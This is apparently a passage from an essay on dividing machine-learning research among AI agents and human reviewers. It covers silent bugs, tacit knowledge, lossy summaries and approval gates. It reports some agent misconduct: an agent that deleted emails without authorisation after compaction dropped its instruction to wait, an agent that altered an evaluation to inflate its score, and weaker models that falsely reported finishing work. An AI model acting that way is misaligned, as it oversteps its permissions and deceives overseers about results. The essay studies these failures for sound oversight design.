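A single diagnostic step can therefore require dozens of runs. These can run in parallel, so they add more to the cost than to the waiting time. The greater danger is that the researcher runs only one seed, trusts the result and bases the next five tests on it.

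### Silent failures and entanglement

Practitioners were describing these problems long before agents took over much of the work. Andrej Karpathy's widely read *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) warned that a misconfigured network raises an error only if its author is lucky. Usually it will train but "silently work a bit worse", leaving the researcher to explain a number without an error that points to the faulty code. Karpathy recommended starting with something simple, adding one piece of complexity at a time, and predicting what each addition should do before testing it.

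*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a bug whose cause nobody had listed in advance. Rahtz was rebuilding a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that learned from human preferences. Training kept failing, and it took a couple of months to trace the fault to the way the code rescaled rewards and pixel values. The part of the system that received the pixels had a good accuracy score, which gave no reason to suspect it. Then Rahtz tried feeding the network the difference between successive video frames, and training improved much more than it should have in such a simple environment. Instead of keeping the improvement and moving on, Rahtz asked why it had helped so much, and realised that subtracting frames blanked out the background, which hinted at a scaling problem.

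Nobody could have listed that test in advance, because its value came from an odd result that Rahtz had not been looking for. Getting the system to work in one supposedly easy environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

Rahtz also found a mistake in the network's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Correcting it broke training completely, although the network's prediction accuracy looked exactly the same. A person reviewing only that correction would have rightly approved it.

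Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already given a general explanation in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Engineers usually divide software into parts they can change separately. Machine learning weakens those divisions because the model adjusts to everything it receives, including errors. If one input has been wrong for a year, the model has learned to work with the wrong values, and correcting them can make its predictions worse. They called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to settings, sampling methods and data selection as well as inputs.

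The rule is an exaggeration, since many changes make no measurable difference, but the effect can be large. Henderson and colleagues tried a larger network with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, on a simulated hopping robot. The average score rose from 2,674 to 2,980 with TRPO but fell from 2,790 to 61 with PPO. They suggest that PPO might need a different learning rate or a different limit on the size of its updates to work with the larger network. Whether a larger network helps therefore depends on the other settings, so testing it once as a subtask doesn't settle the question for other settings.

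### How well agents find these faults

By 2026 agents were finding many faults of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%. That is strong evidence that an agent can take over much of the search through code and logs. It is weaker evidence about the flat sycophancy score, because every problem in the test needed a known answer so that it could be graded, and the flat score may not come from a bug at all.

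A silent failure also affected some results in the same document. When OpenAI published it on September 3, the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, looked plausible. OpenAI revised some of those scores on September 22 because someone had misconfigured the evaluation.

Some debugging does split into short pieces, each with its own check. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied silent errors in the software that runs language models after training. In one case, a fault lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard test without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. The cause was that the software limited how far back the model could look in every layer, when it should have done so in only some layers.

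Their system, Ekka, uses the fact that a slower but correct version of the same model usually exists. It runs both versions on the same prompt and records what each component produces. An agent works out which components correspond and writes code to line up their outputs. The system then computes, for each pair,

error ratio = ‖suspect − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

where "reference" is the correct version at the usual low numerical precision and "exact" is the correct version at full precision. A ratio near 1 means that the suspect component is off by no more than ordinary rounding. In the tests, 99% of correct components stayed below about 1.4, and the faulty ones started at 3.1. The system looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high.

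On 17 real bugs, Ekka named the faulty component among its top three suspects 80% of the time on the first attempt, and cost about $30 per bug. This was 28% better than one general coding agent and 34% better than another. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. On a subset of nine bugs, removing one of the checks between stages, an automatic check of how the agent had matched the components, reduced first-attempt success from 84% to 47%.

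Ekka avoids a long series of guesses by measuring every component in one pass, which is possible only because it has a correct version to compare against. A new experiment has no known correct result, but a researcher can often compare the parts that aren't new, such as the training loop, with a trusted library.

Without that kind of structure, agents tend to fix on one explanation. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from large distributed systems and found that this tunnel vision was a recurring weakness. These were not machine-learning systems, but the habit would be at least as harmful in a machine-learning experiment, where an agent that stops at its first explanation may abandon a good idea because of a bug.

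### Ten weeks of experiments by one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that used about 150 training jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours to try to improve an unusual image classifier. The classifier compares its feature channels with one another, whereas most such models compare parts of the image. The agent proposed one change at a time, wrote the code, submitted the job and read the result. If the score beat the best so far, the agent kept the change and built on it; otherwise, it undid the change.

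On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change, adding a standard type of layer that the design lacked, produced four-fifths of the gain. Many later ideas came from earlier results. The agent raised the learning rate and gained 0.77 points, raised it again and gained 0.19, then raised it once more and lost 0.55. After most successes, it ran another test to isolate what had helped.

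Much of this didn't need to happen in sequence. The agent could have tried the three learning rates at the same time. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time so that the effect of each change would be clear, but parallel runs that each made one change to the same starting point would have shown those effects just as clearly. Checking whether a setting still works under a new design does have to wait until the design has changed, and the agent did return to the learning rate after reorganising the network.

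The agent's most basic mistake was to trust single runs. It accepted four changes that each raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in a test set of 10,000. The brief had suggested checking results with several seeds, but the agent never proposed it. The rule of keeping any change that beats the best score makes this worse. If an agent tries 29 changes that have no effect, and every run is equally noisy, it will still accept about three of them on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30), because the nth run, counting the baseline as the first, has a 1/n chance of being the best so far.

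During its long plateau on CIFAR-10, the agent accepted six of 29 changes. One gained 0.68 points and is probably a real improvement. The other five gained between 0.01 and 0.13 points, and we can't tell from single runs which of them had any effect. A lucky score also becomes the score that later changes have to beat, so the agent may have rejected some changes that worked.

The agent also relied on old conclusions after conditions changed, and didn't retest its settings until the new brief told it to. The earlier gain of 0.68 points came from turning off two techniques that blend training images. When the project moved to a model nearly four times as large and a dataset with 100 classes, turning one of them back on gained 0.77 points. The better choice also reversed for two other settings. Since the model, the dataset and parts of the evaluation all changed together, it isn't clear which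 caused the reversals.

Towards the end, the agent wrote in its log that it should move to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on their keep-or-undo rule, which prevented the agent from combining two changes that fail separately but work together. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one run, with no second agent under a different rule for comparison.

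People intervened nine times, counting the original brief and the decision to stop. They also gave the agent access to published research, told it to stop polling the job scheduler, pointed out a plateau and moved it to harder datasets. They never chose an individual experiment, but one revised brief listed five possible directions, and the agent later tried versions of all five. Someone also spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns while the project was active. This was much less supervision than a check after every run, but the agent got out of its first long plateau only after people changed what it was allowed to do.

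### What waiting for approval costs

The typical run in that project took 2.5 hours. Twelve such runs, each depending on the one before, take 30 hours if the agent starts each run as soon as the last one finishes. If each result waits six hours for a person, they take 102 hours, and the machines are idle for 72 of those hours even if the reviewer needs only ten minutes per result.

| Arrangement of twelve runs | No waiting | Six-hour wait at each gate |
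|---|---|---|
| One at a time, gate after each | 30 hours | 102 hours |
| One at a time, gate after every fourth | 30 hours | 48 hours |
| Three rounds of four at once, gate after each round | 7.5 hours | 25.5 hours |

With parallel runs, a person can approve every round and the project will still finish sooner than if an unattended agent did one run at a time. This requires four times as many machines, and it works only if the twelve runs don't each depend on the result of the one before.

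A six-hour wait after each of the roughly 130 runs that lasted more than five minutes would have added a month to the ten-week project.

### Shortening the chain

There is a good reply to all this, which is that researchers can remove most of the sequence before it starts. In the sycophancy experiment, a script could run several checks in a few minutes, before the half-hour training run:

- compare the exact text of one training example and one test example, to catch a template mismatch;
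- confirm that the answers, and only the answers, count towards the loss;
- train on eight examples and see whether the model can memorise them;
- search for test questions in the training set;
- score two models known to behave differently, and confirm that the scores differ.

The last check would have caught the loading fault even if no one had suspected it. Once written, the checks need no human judgement, and a person can approve the whole set in one step. Most of the remaining problems come from settings and noise, which parallel runs can address. Three learning rates with 16 seeds each make 48 runs, which use 24 GPU-hours but finish in half an hour if enough machines are free.

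Small-scale tests help too, but they are better at finding bugs than at choosing settings. Code that hides the answers from a tiny model will also hide them from a large one. The best learning rate or data mixture for a small model may not carry over to a large one, as the reversals in the ten-week project suggest. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 that small-scale results rarely reflect what happens at full scale. The final settings usually need at least one full-size test, and if it fails, the diagnosis starts again with slower runs.

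Launching many runs in parallel helped Rahtz only up to a point, because someone who moves too fast may never work out what evidence they need. When runs took up to ten hours, Rahtz made progress by starting fewer of them and thinking through the possible causes before each one, for up to an hour or sometimes several days. Keeping a log of nearly every passing thought also helped, since some faults became clear only when Rahtz compared results and ideas from days or weeks apart.

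## What is lost when work passes to someone without the context

By the tenth day of the sycophancy experiment, the researcher has built up tacit context, which is knowledge that a worker uses but has not written down. The evaluation script once loaded the original weights, so she is suspicious of any new score close to the baseline's 52%. One high learning rate looked bad, but she doesn't count it as a failure because that run stopped early when the machine ran out of memory. A dozen of the 200 test questions have debatable answers, and she discounts any gain that comes only from those. Someone who takes over from her notes has to work without this knowledge and may spend days rediscovering it.

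Knowledge missing from the file would limit splitting in principle only if nobody could write it down. The researcher could have written down those three facts in five minutes, so better notes would solve the problem in this case.

### Skill that does not travel in writing

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much expert knowledge can't be written down. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how they do it. A pupil has to work out how to follow a teacher's instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher couldn't say. Polanyi's examples include medical diagnosis, where textbooks list the symptoms but students learn to recognise a disease only at the bedside. Reading a training log is probably a similar skill. An experienced researcher may see that a loss curve looks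 wrong before she can say why.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge moves between laboratories. In 1971 he interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that were building TEA lasers, a kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody in the study had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one.

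In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained what the written sources left out. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

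The laser is weaker support for Polanyi than it first appears, because an instruction like "Keep that lead short" is easy to write. The trouble was that the successful laboratories often didn't know which features mattered, and they also passed on requirements that didn't matter. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which defeated a laboratory that tried it. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

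A later case comes closer to what Polanyi meant. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals could ring for a very long time, with a quality factor of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999, when a Glasgow team passed 100 million after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian physicist. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, some of what the team learned was easy to state, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread and using a weaker vacuum for trial runs. But the thread also had to be greased, which the physicist sometimes did by running it behind his ear, and nobody could say exactly how much grease was right.

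Collins defines tacit knowledge as things scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, diagrams or formulae. This definition covers both knowledge that can't be written down and knowledge that just hasn't been. Collins's five categories help to separate the two, and the last two columns of the table apply these categories to machine learning.

| Category | Sapphire example | Machine-learning example | Can a file carry it? |
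|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed: left out for secrecy or lack of space | The weaker vacuum for trial runs | Failed runs missing from a write-up | Yes |
| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realise the learner needs it | The very short thread | The run that stopped early | Yes, if someone thinks to include it |
| Ostensive: possible to show but not to describe | The right amount of grease | An odd-looking loss curve | Yes, as the curve itself |
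| Unrecognised: the expert doesn't know it matters | Some of the choices about the thread | A library version that changes the result | Often, if software logs it |
| Uncognised: people do it without knowing how | None | A sense of which odd result to pursue | No |

Machine learning has an advantage over physics here, since software can record every command, setting and number, and nobody has to handle equipment by hand. Most of what the researcher knows on day ten could go into a file. Collins also came to think that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", in a passage Kiesling quotes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*.

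A file can't hold judgement, but a handoff loses it only if the next worker doesn't already have it. Two copies of the same AI model have the same trained judgement, even if they can explain little of it, so one can take over from the other without losing any. Judgement may be lost when work passes between a person and an agent, in either direction.

### Predicting what the next worker will need

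Mismatched salience is the more common problem, because whoever writes a handoff note has to guess which facts will matter later. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents' working memory, contains a short argument that no summary can fully solve this. A summary C is shorter than the history H it describes, so two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), with H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose one experiment failed because a higher learning rate ruined the model, and another failed because the machine ran out of memory. Both notes might read "higher learning rate didn't work". A worker deciding whether to try it again needs to know which happened, and can't tell from the note. A longer note lowers this risk but doesn't remove it unless the writer knows what the later questions will be. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to drop exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions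 first. Someone debugging an experiment needs exactly those details.

The argument applies to summaries, so it doesn't apply if the next worker gets the full record. That worker then has to spend time finding the relevant part.

### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organisation, spent several years testing how far thinking can be divided among people who each see only a small part of a problem. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can call on 100 more, the group does about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works longer than 15 minutes. The idea appealed to alignment researchers because a model can learn to imitate what people do in short, narrow tasks, and they hoped that many such tasks would add up to more than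 one person could do.

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a simpler version of this as a relay. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers worked a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

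That is 12 hours of work for each solution, but the puzzles received an average of only 72 minutes each, and 15 of them had chains of no more than five people. One person working throughout might also have failed to solve many of them in that time, and the experiment had no control group of people working alone. Goldhaber, who led the project, said it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results, and didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

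In the individual chains, implementation was easier to hand over than diagnosis. The longest chain, with 41 players and almost seven hours of work, probably failed because of a one-line bug that was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the code, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same player made good progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

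In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought also tested whether people could judge an argument by checking its steps separately. Experts read film reviews and made true or false claims about them, supporting each with smaller claims and quotations. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the others. With the most favourable settings, chosen after the fact, the combined judgements accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. Other reasonable settings gave much worse results.

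Under one of those settings, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The signs that they were older were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. Someone reviewing one piece of an experiment could make the same mistake, for example by approving a comparison without noticing that nobody mentions a second seed.

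### Knowledge that waits for a cue

A more basic objection to dividing up thought is that most of what people know comes to mind when something reminds them of it, rather than when they look for it. A colleague may say nothing for the first hour of a meeting, until someone suggests something she tried last week and she explains why it failed. If she had handed in a report and left before the meeting, she would probably not have mentioned it, because she couldn't have known that anyone would suggest it.

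The same could happen in the sycophancy experiment. If a new method scores 52.5%, the researcher who spent a day on the loading fault immediately wonders whether the script has loaded the old weights again. A new worker may have a note saying that someone fixed the fault, but 52.5% looks like an ordinary disappointing result, so nothing prompts the worker to look for it.

The usual reply is that subtasks don't have to be tiny. A worker can spend an hour on a problem, write down everything learned and pass it on. The work is still split, and the question becomes how much of it the next person repeats. The reply is stronger for AI models because each new copy brings all of its general knowledge to every subtask. It lacks the history of the project, but if that history is short enough, it can read all of it before starting. It will then have read the note about the loading fault by the time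 the 52.5% appears.

I expect this to work for a project of a few days, but less well for one of several months. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that models become less accurate as their input grows, with drops of 14% to 85%, even when the input still contains everything they need. An agent that has read every log may still fail to connect a line in one of them with the number it is looking at.

### Keeping the project in files

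*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on how much a written record helps. It describes AiScientist, a system in which one agent coordinates the project and calls on specialists to read the project's source paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. The coordinator sends each specialist a short instruction and gets back a short summary. The details go into shared files: logs that agents can add to but not overwrite, plans and analyses that keep their earlier versions, and temporary notes. Each specialist starts from a brief index of these files and opens the ones it needs. A specialist that returns to the project hours later can see what was tried, what failed and which questions are still open.

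The researchers tested AiScientist on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch, and on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions. Each attempt had 24 hours and one graphics processor. The table gives the results with GLM-5 as the underlying model.

| System | PaperBench score | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Best simpler system with the same model | 22.6 | 65% |
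| AiScientist without the shared files | 27.3 | 50% |
| AiScientist | 33.7 | 82% |

Removing the files lowered AiScientist's PaperBench score by 6.4 points, a little over half of its lead over the simpler agent. On MLE-Bench Lite, its result fell by 32 percentage points, or seven of the 22 competitions. The agents still submitted valid entries nearly as often and won about as many bronze medals, but they won far fewer silvers and golds. So a team without a record can get a first version running but falls behind when it has to improve that version over many rounds. On PaperBench, the better attempts without the files also needed more coding and more experiments than the weaker ones. When agents had the files, they put more of their effort into checking in the better attempts.

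This is good evidence that handoffs lose something important and that files can preserve much of it, but weaker evidence that a team with files beats one capable agent. The simpler agents on PaperBench were basic, and OpenAI's Codex, running the stronger GPT-5.5 as a single reference system, scored 29.5 there and won medals in 68% of competitions. No person approved any of the handoffs. The ablation removes files from a system designed around them, which probably exaggerates their value to other systems. But Gao and colleagues' agent at Meta also did better with written domain knowledge, so the benefit isn't limited to this design.

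### A single agent forgets too

An agent that does a long job alone can also lose context, so it would be unfair to compare these handoffs with an agent that remembers everything. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job can exceed it. The software around the agent then usually prompts the model to summarise its work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself.

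*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early compaction happened on three long benchmarks, including PaperBench. Earlier compaction made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 60% on three PaperBench papers with late compaction and 38% with early compaction. The researchers think early compaction did little harm to most models because the models could reread their code and results from disk.

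The agents' instructions had no such backup. One benchmark set three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

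Losing an instruction in a summary can have serious consequences. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. The agent used a fairly small open model, so current frontier agents may do better. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that summaries also made agents less able to keep track of what they had finished and what remained. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) saw instructions drift in long research runs.

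A single long-running agent therefore keeps its context only until the window fills. After that, the practical difference between one agent and a series of agents is who decides what to pass on, and when. Short pieces have an advantage here because there is less history to summarize. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept about 90% of users' side instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew towards 100,000. Storing the instructions in a list separate from the summary kept over 90% of them even in long histories.

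Saving the full history does not reliably help an agent. When Salle and colleagues wrote it to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, no model improved beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 38% to about 24% on PaperBench. This seems to conflict with the AiScientist result, but AiScientist's files are sorted by purpose and indexed, while these agents were given an unsorted, unindexed transcript of several hundred thousand tokens. They also already had their working files, so the transcript could add less information.

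### Cheap for the agent, expensive for the person

A well-organised record can make it very cheap to pass work from one agent to another. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an agent can read a 300,000-token history for $3. A person would need nearly 16 hours to read the same history, which is about 225,000 words, and at the $150 an hour used earlier that would cost about $2,300. No one will do that at a gate, so the person reads a summary instead, with the risks that summaries carry. A record that makes handovers between agents easy can make this worse, because the project moves faster and the reviewer falls further behind.

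The person can still use the record without reading it all. She can ask an agent to find every run at a particular learning rate, then open the logs herself. This works well for questions she thinks to ask, but it doesn't help with the 52.5% figure, which would have made her suspicious if she had been there for the loading fault.

It would help if experimenters reported how hard a result was to get, as Collins proposed in 2001. They would state how many months and failed attempts the first success took, and how many attempts a success takes now. For an agent's experiment, the report might say that the agent tried 29 changes, kept six, ran one seed of each and abandoned two runs after crashes. A reviewer can read that in ten seconds and learn more about how far to trust the best score than she would from a page describing the winning method. Requiring the same entries every time also makes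 missing evidence easier to notice, because a blank beside "seeds" is hard to overlook. Noticing missing evidence was the main difficulty for Ought's judges.

The record also needs to include the reviewer's decisions. Suppose she approves the next stage on condition that nobody trains on the test questions, but says so only in conversation. Compaction tends to drop instructions like this, so they should go in a separate list that every new worker receives in full.

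Keeping the same reviewer throughout also helps. She builds up tacit context from one gate to the next and needs to read only what has changed. A different reviewer at each gate would have to catch up first, which could easily take longer than the hour or so at which splitting stopped being worthwhile in the earlier cost example.

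## Experiment pipelines with human approval between stages

A-MLE, a pipeline that Gao and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps one agent on a project from start to finish and brings in an engineer at gates between the stages. They built it to improve the models that rank advertisements, each of which predicts something like whether a person will click on an advert. Meta has dozens of these models, with different data and designs, and engineers often don't have time to try a technique that helps one model on the others.

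A session starts with a model, an objective and a computing budget, and ends with either a proposal to change the model or a documented null result. Gao and colleagues list five stages and four gates. The stages are hypothesis generation, exploration strategy, experiment execution, result analysis, and a shared record that the agent reads at the start and adds to at the end.

| Before the gate, the agent | At the gate, the engineer |
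|---|---|
| Reads the model's settings, scores and history, and proposes a few techniques with reasons | Approves a hypothesis or substitutes another |
| Plans which runs to do within the budget | Confirms the runs and the computing they will use |
| Writes the code, trains, repairs failed runs and analyses the results | Confirms the results and the statistics |
| Writes a proposal | Revises it and sends it to Meta's usual review |

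The engineer can also ask for changes or end the session at any gate.

Most of the work happens between the second and third gates. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, runs type checks, unit tests and a short trial, and then submits the full training job. It suspends itself until the job finishes. If the job fails, the agent works out whether the machines or the training caused the problem, and retries, changes the code or settings, or reports the failure. Gao and colleagues cap the number of retries to save compute, and a small minority of runs reach the cap and need a person.

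The agent compares each finished run with the current baseline, because an old copy would miss colleagues' updates. It also looks for groups of users or adverts on which the new version does worse, and automatically repeats a run if the results vary too much. The shared record is kept in text files under version control, organised by technique and by model, and an engineer can review a new entry like any code change. The agent got its best results when it took a technique that had worked on one model and tried it on a similar one. It struggled with models whose baselines had recently changed.

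### What Meta measured

The first test consisted of single-step questions about one experimental model's settings, metrics and infrastructure. A-MLE answered 68% correctly, compared with 16% for an agent that had machine-learning tools but no knowledge of Meta's systems, and 8% for a language model without tools. A-MLE correctly answered every question about changing a job's settings, while the other two scored below 40% on those questions.

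The single questions, a third of which the system got wrong, were probably harder than the steps of an ordinary job. If they were typical, that error rate would ruin most experiments, but with the better language models, it averaged task completeness in the high nineties on four longer jobs, such as running copies of a baseline to measure how much its scores vary.

In open-ended exploration on the same model, A-MLE reduced prediction error by 0.44% when it pursued one hypothesis, 0.58% over several rounds, and 2.56% when it drew hypotheses from several sources. These results are reported without margins of error, and they come from stored data, so they don't show how the changes would affect live advertising. The largest gain came from a later generation of the system, and none of the three results measures the effect of the gates.

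Gao and colleagues report their other main results without exact numbers. The agent completed "multiple times" as many iterations per engineer-week as engineers working by hand, its training runs succeeded more often, and its proposals passed review at a much higher rate. They don't report how often engineers changed or rejected something at each gate, or how long the agent waited for them, so it is hard to tell how much the gates contributed.

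### Which checks catch the errors

Stopping for approval before training can save money if runs are expensive. Suppose a run uses 500 GPU-hours at $3 each, or $1,500, and half an hour of review costs $75. The review pays for itself if it prevents a wasted run more than one time in twenty. A half-hour sycophancy run costs only $1.50 at the same price, so a ten-minute review at $25 can't pay for itself by saving compute. The reason to require approval for such a run is to stop a wrong result from misdirecting later work.

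Gao and colleagues cite catching a hallucinated code change before training as an example of what their gates do. But according to their own list, the engineer approves the plan before the agent writes the code and doesn't look at the work again until the runs have finished. So the automatic checks before launch have to catch that error, and Gao and colleagues credit those checks with catching it when they discuss failures.

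They describe five recurring failures. The agent calls functions that don't exist, which the automatic checks catch, though this uses some compute. An apparent gain disappears because colleagues have improved the baseline; comparing with the current baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A brief infrastructure fault looks like unstable training, so the agent abandons a good idea; Meta extended the retry process to tell the two apart. The agent promotes a result from a single seed, which happens much less now that noisy runs repeat automatically. Finally, weaker language models invent job identifiers or falsely report that they have finished.

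The language model also affects how the agent responds to stressful, competitive prompts. With these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its earlier gains. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

The remedies that Gao and colleagues describe for these failures are all automatic. The engineers seem to matter more at the start of the session, when they choose what to try, and at the end, when they judge whether the result is worth adopting. Some work failed the final review. The agent tried self-supervised pretraining (training on unlabelled data) on at least eight models, and most of those proposals passed without rework. It also tried general changes to the optimiser or the loss on at least eight models, with mixed results.

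Meta's engineers noticed these failures, but a silent one could pass every check. If this pipeline had the fault from the sycophancy experiment, where the evaluation script kept loading the original weights, the code would still pass its tests and the trial run would finish. Repeated runs would agree closely because they all tested the same model, so the rule for noisy results would not apply. The agent would correctly find that 53% is not significantly better than 52%, and the engineer would confirm the statistics. The session would end with a documented null result, which counts as a completed iteration. The false conclusion would also enter the shared record, so an agent later working on a similar model might skip a method that works.

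### Approving work without taking it over

The agent stops for approval four times, yet Gao and colleagues credit most of its throughput gain to moving between phases "without engineer-mediated handoffs". These are compatible because an engineer can approve work without taking it over. She reads the results and makes a decision, then the same agent continues with what it has learned. In the semi-automated arrangement they used for comparison, the engineer chose the hypotheses, used scripts to launch and evaluate runs, interpreted each script's output, and set up the next step herself. Throughput rose less under that arrangement, and the models improved less.

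This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handoffs. A-MLE's agent also chose its own hypotheses and could repair failures that would stop a script. A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks with four gates, one gate and none.

The measure also leaves out time spent waiting. Gao and colleagues count iterations per engineer-week, so an agent that sits idle all night before an engineer approves its plan scores no lower. This may be reasonable for Meta, which has many models to work on. Suppose each session needs 72 hours of computing and waits six hours at each of four approval gates. A single session leaves its machines idle for a quarter of the 96 hours, but four sessions with staggered gates could share three sets of machines and keep them almost fully busy. A researcher with one experiment, in which each run depends on the last, has nothing else to run during the waits.

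The agent can debug between the second and third gates without approval. This suits debugging, because each test depends on the previous result and a gate after every retry would bring back the long waits. But a fix can change the experiment. If the sycophancy run exceeds the machine's memory, the agent might shorten the training examples and cut off the user's mistaken opinion. The run would then finish, but it would no longer train the model to resist that opinion.

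An engineer who sees only the scores at the next gate could easily miss this. Software can list every difference between the approved plan and the code that ran, and the agent could attach that list. The engineer would still have to recognise which differences matter.

### Replacing the person with an AI reviewer

In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI does much of the reviewing. The system improves a language model by training it further. A main agent assigns research directions to several workers, each of which prepares data, trains a model and evaluates it. AI reviewers then check the workers' conclusions against the original records and report to the main agent, which decides what to pursue next. Other workers continue during a review, so it doesn't hold up the whole project.

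The researchers tested the system on PostTrainBench, whose seven tasks include mathematics, coding and medical questions. The system had 12 hours and one GPU to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 28.1 |
| RSI-Master without reviewers | 44.7 |
| RSI-Master without parallel workers | 44.9 |
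| RSI-Master without its fixed set of experimental tools | 46.7 |
| Full RSI-Master | 54.5 |
| The developer's own trained version of the model | 66.5 |

Without the reviewers, RSI-Master lost its whole lead over the best competing agent system, which scored 46.5. Creative writing and medical questions account for about two-thirds of the drop, while the score on grade-school arithmetic hardly changed. Du and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons, but a difference of nearly ten points is probably not all due to chance.

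Part of the benefit may come from the reviewers seeing detailed test diagnostics that the workers can't, rather than from better judgement. The reviewers leave the protected questions and answers out of their reports, but can still point out what the model is getting wrong. Removing them therefore removes both a check on errors and a source of guidance. Giving the workers the same diagnostics without a reviewer would show how much of the benefit comes from the information alone.

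Du and colleagues found eleven episodes in which a review report changed the main agent's next action, and seven of them fell in the first fifth of the work. This supports putting more review near the beginning, when changing direction wastes less work.

They also had a human expert give advice partway through a run on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The score rose from 23.33% to 26.67% within 1.65 hours of the advice, while the original run stayed at 23.33% until it ended at 12 hours. The gain is one more correct answer out of 30, in one run, so it is very weak evidence that the expert helped.

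Review takes less work when the agent has a written list of requirements, called a rubric. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company Sakana AI. One agent reads the project's history and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, but can't run experiments. A second agent carries out the plan and gathers evidence for each item in the rubric. Because the plan follows a fixed format, the second agent doesn't have to work out the first one's intentions from a conversation.

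In one test, the system had to find a better algorithm for training a mathematics model. In two of three runs with an agent called Pi, the agent also changed the evaluation. It let the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, while the baseline had only one attempt. This raised the score without improving the training. Neither the task instructions nor the rubric required the evaluation to stay fixed. None of the automatic checks flagged the change, and the researchers found it only in a later manual audit.

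A more complete rubric might not have been enough, because in this system a program becomes the new best version if it runs correctly and scores higher, whether or not it meets the rubric. The agent could have failed a rubric item about the evaluation and still built its next experiment on the inflated result. To act as a gate, the rubric would have to keep programs that fail it from becoming the new best version.

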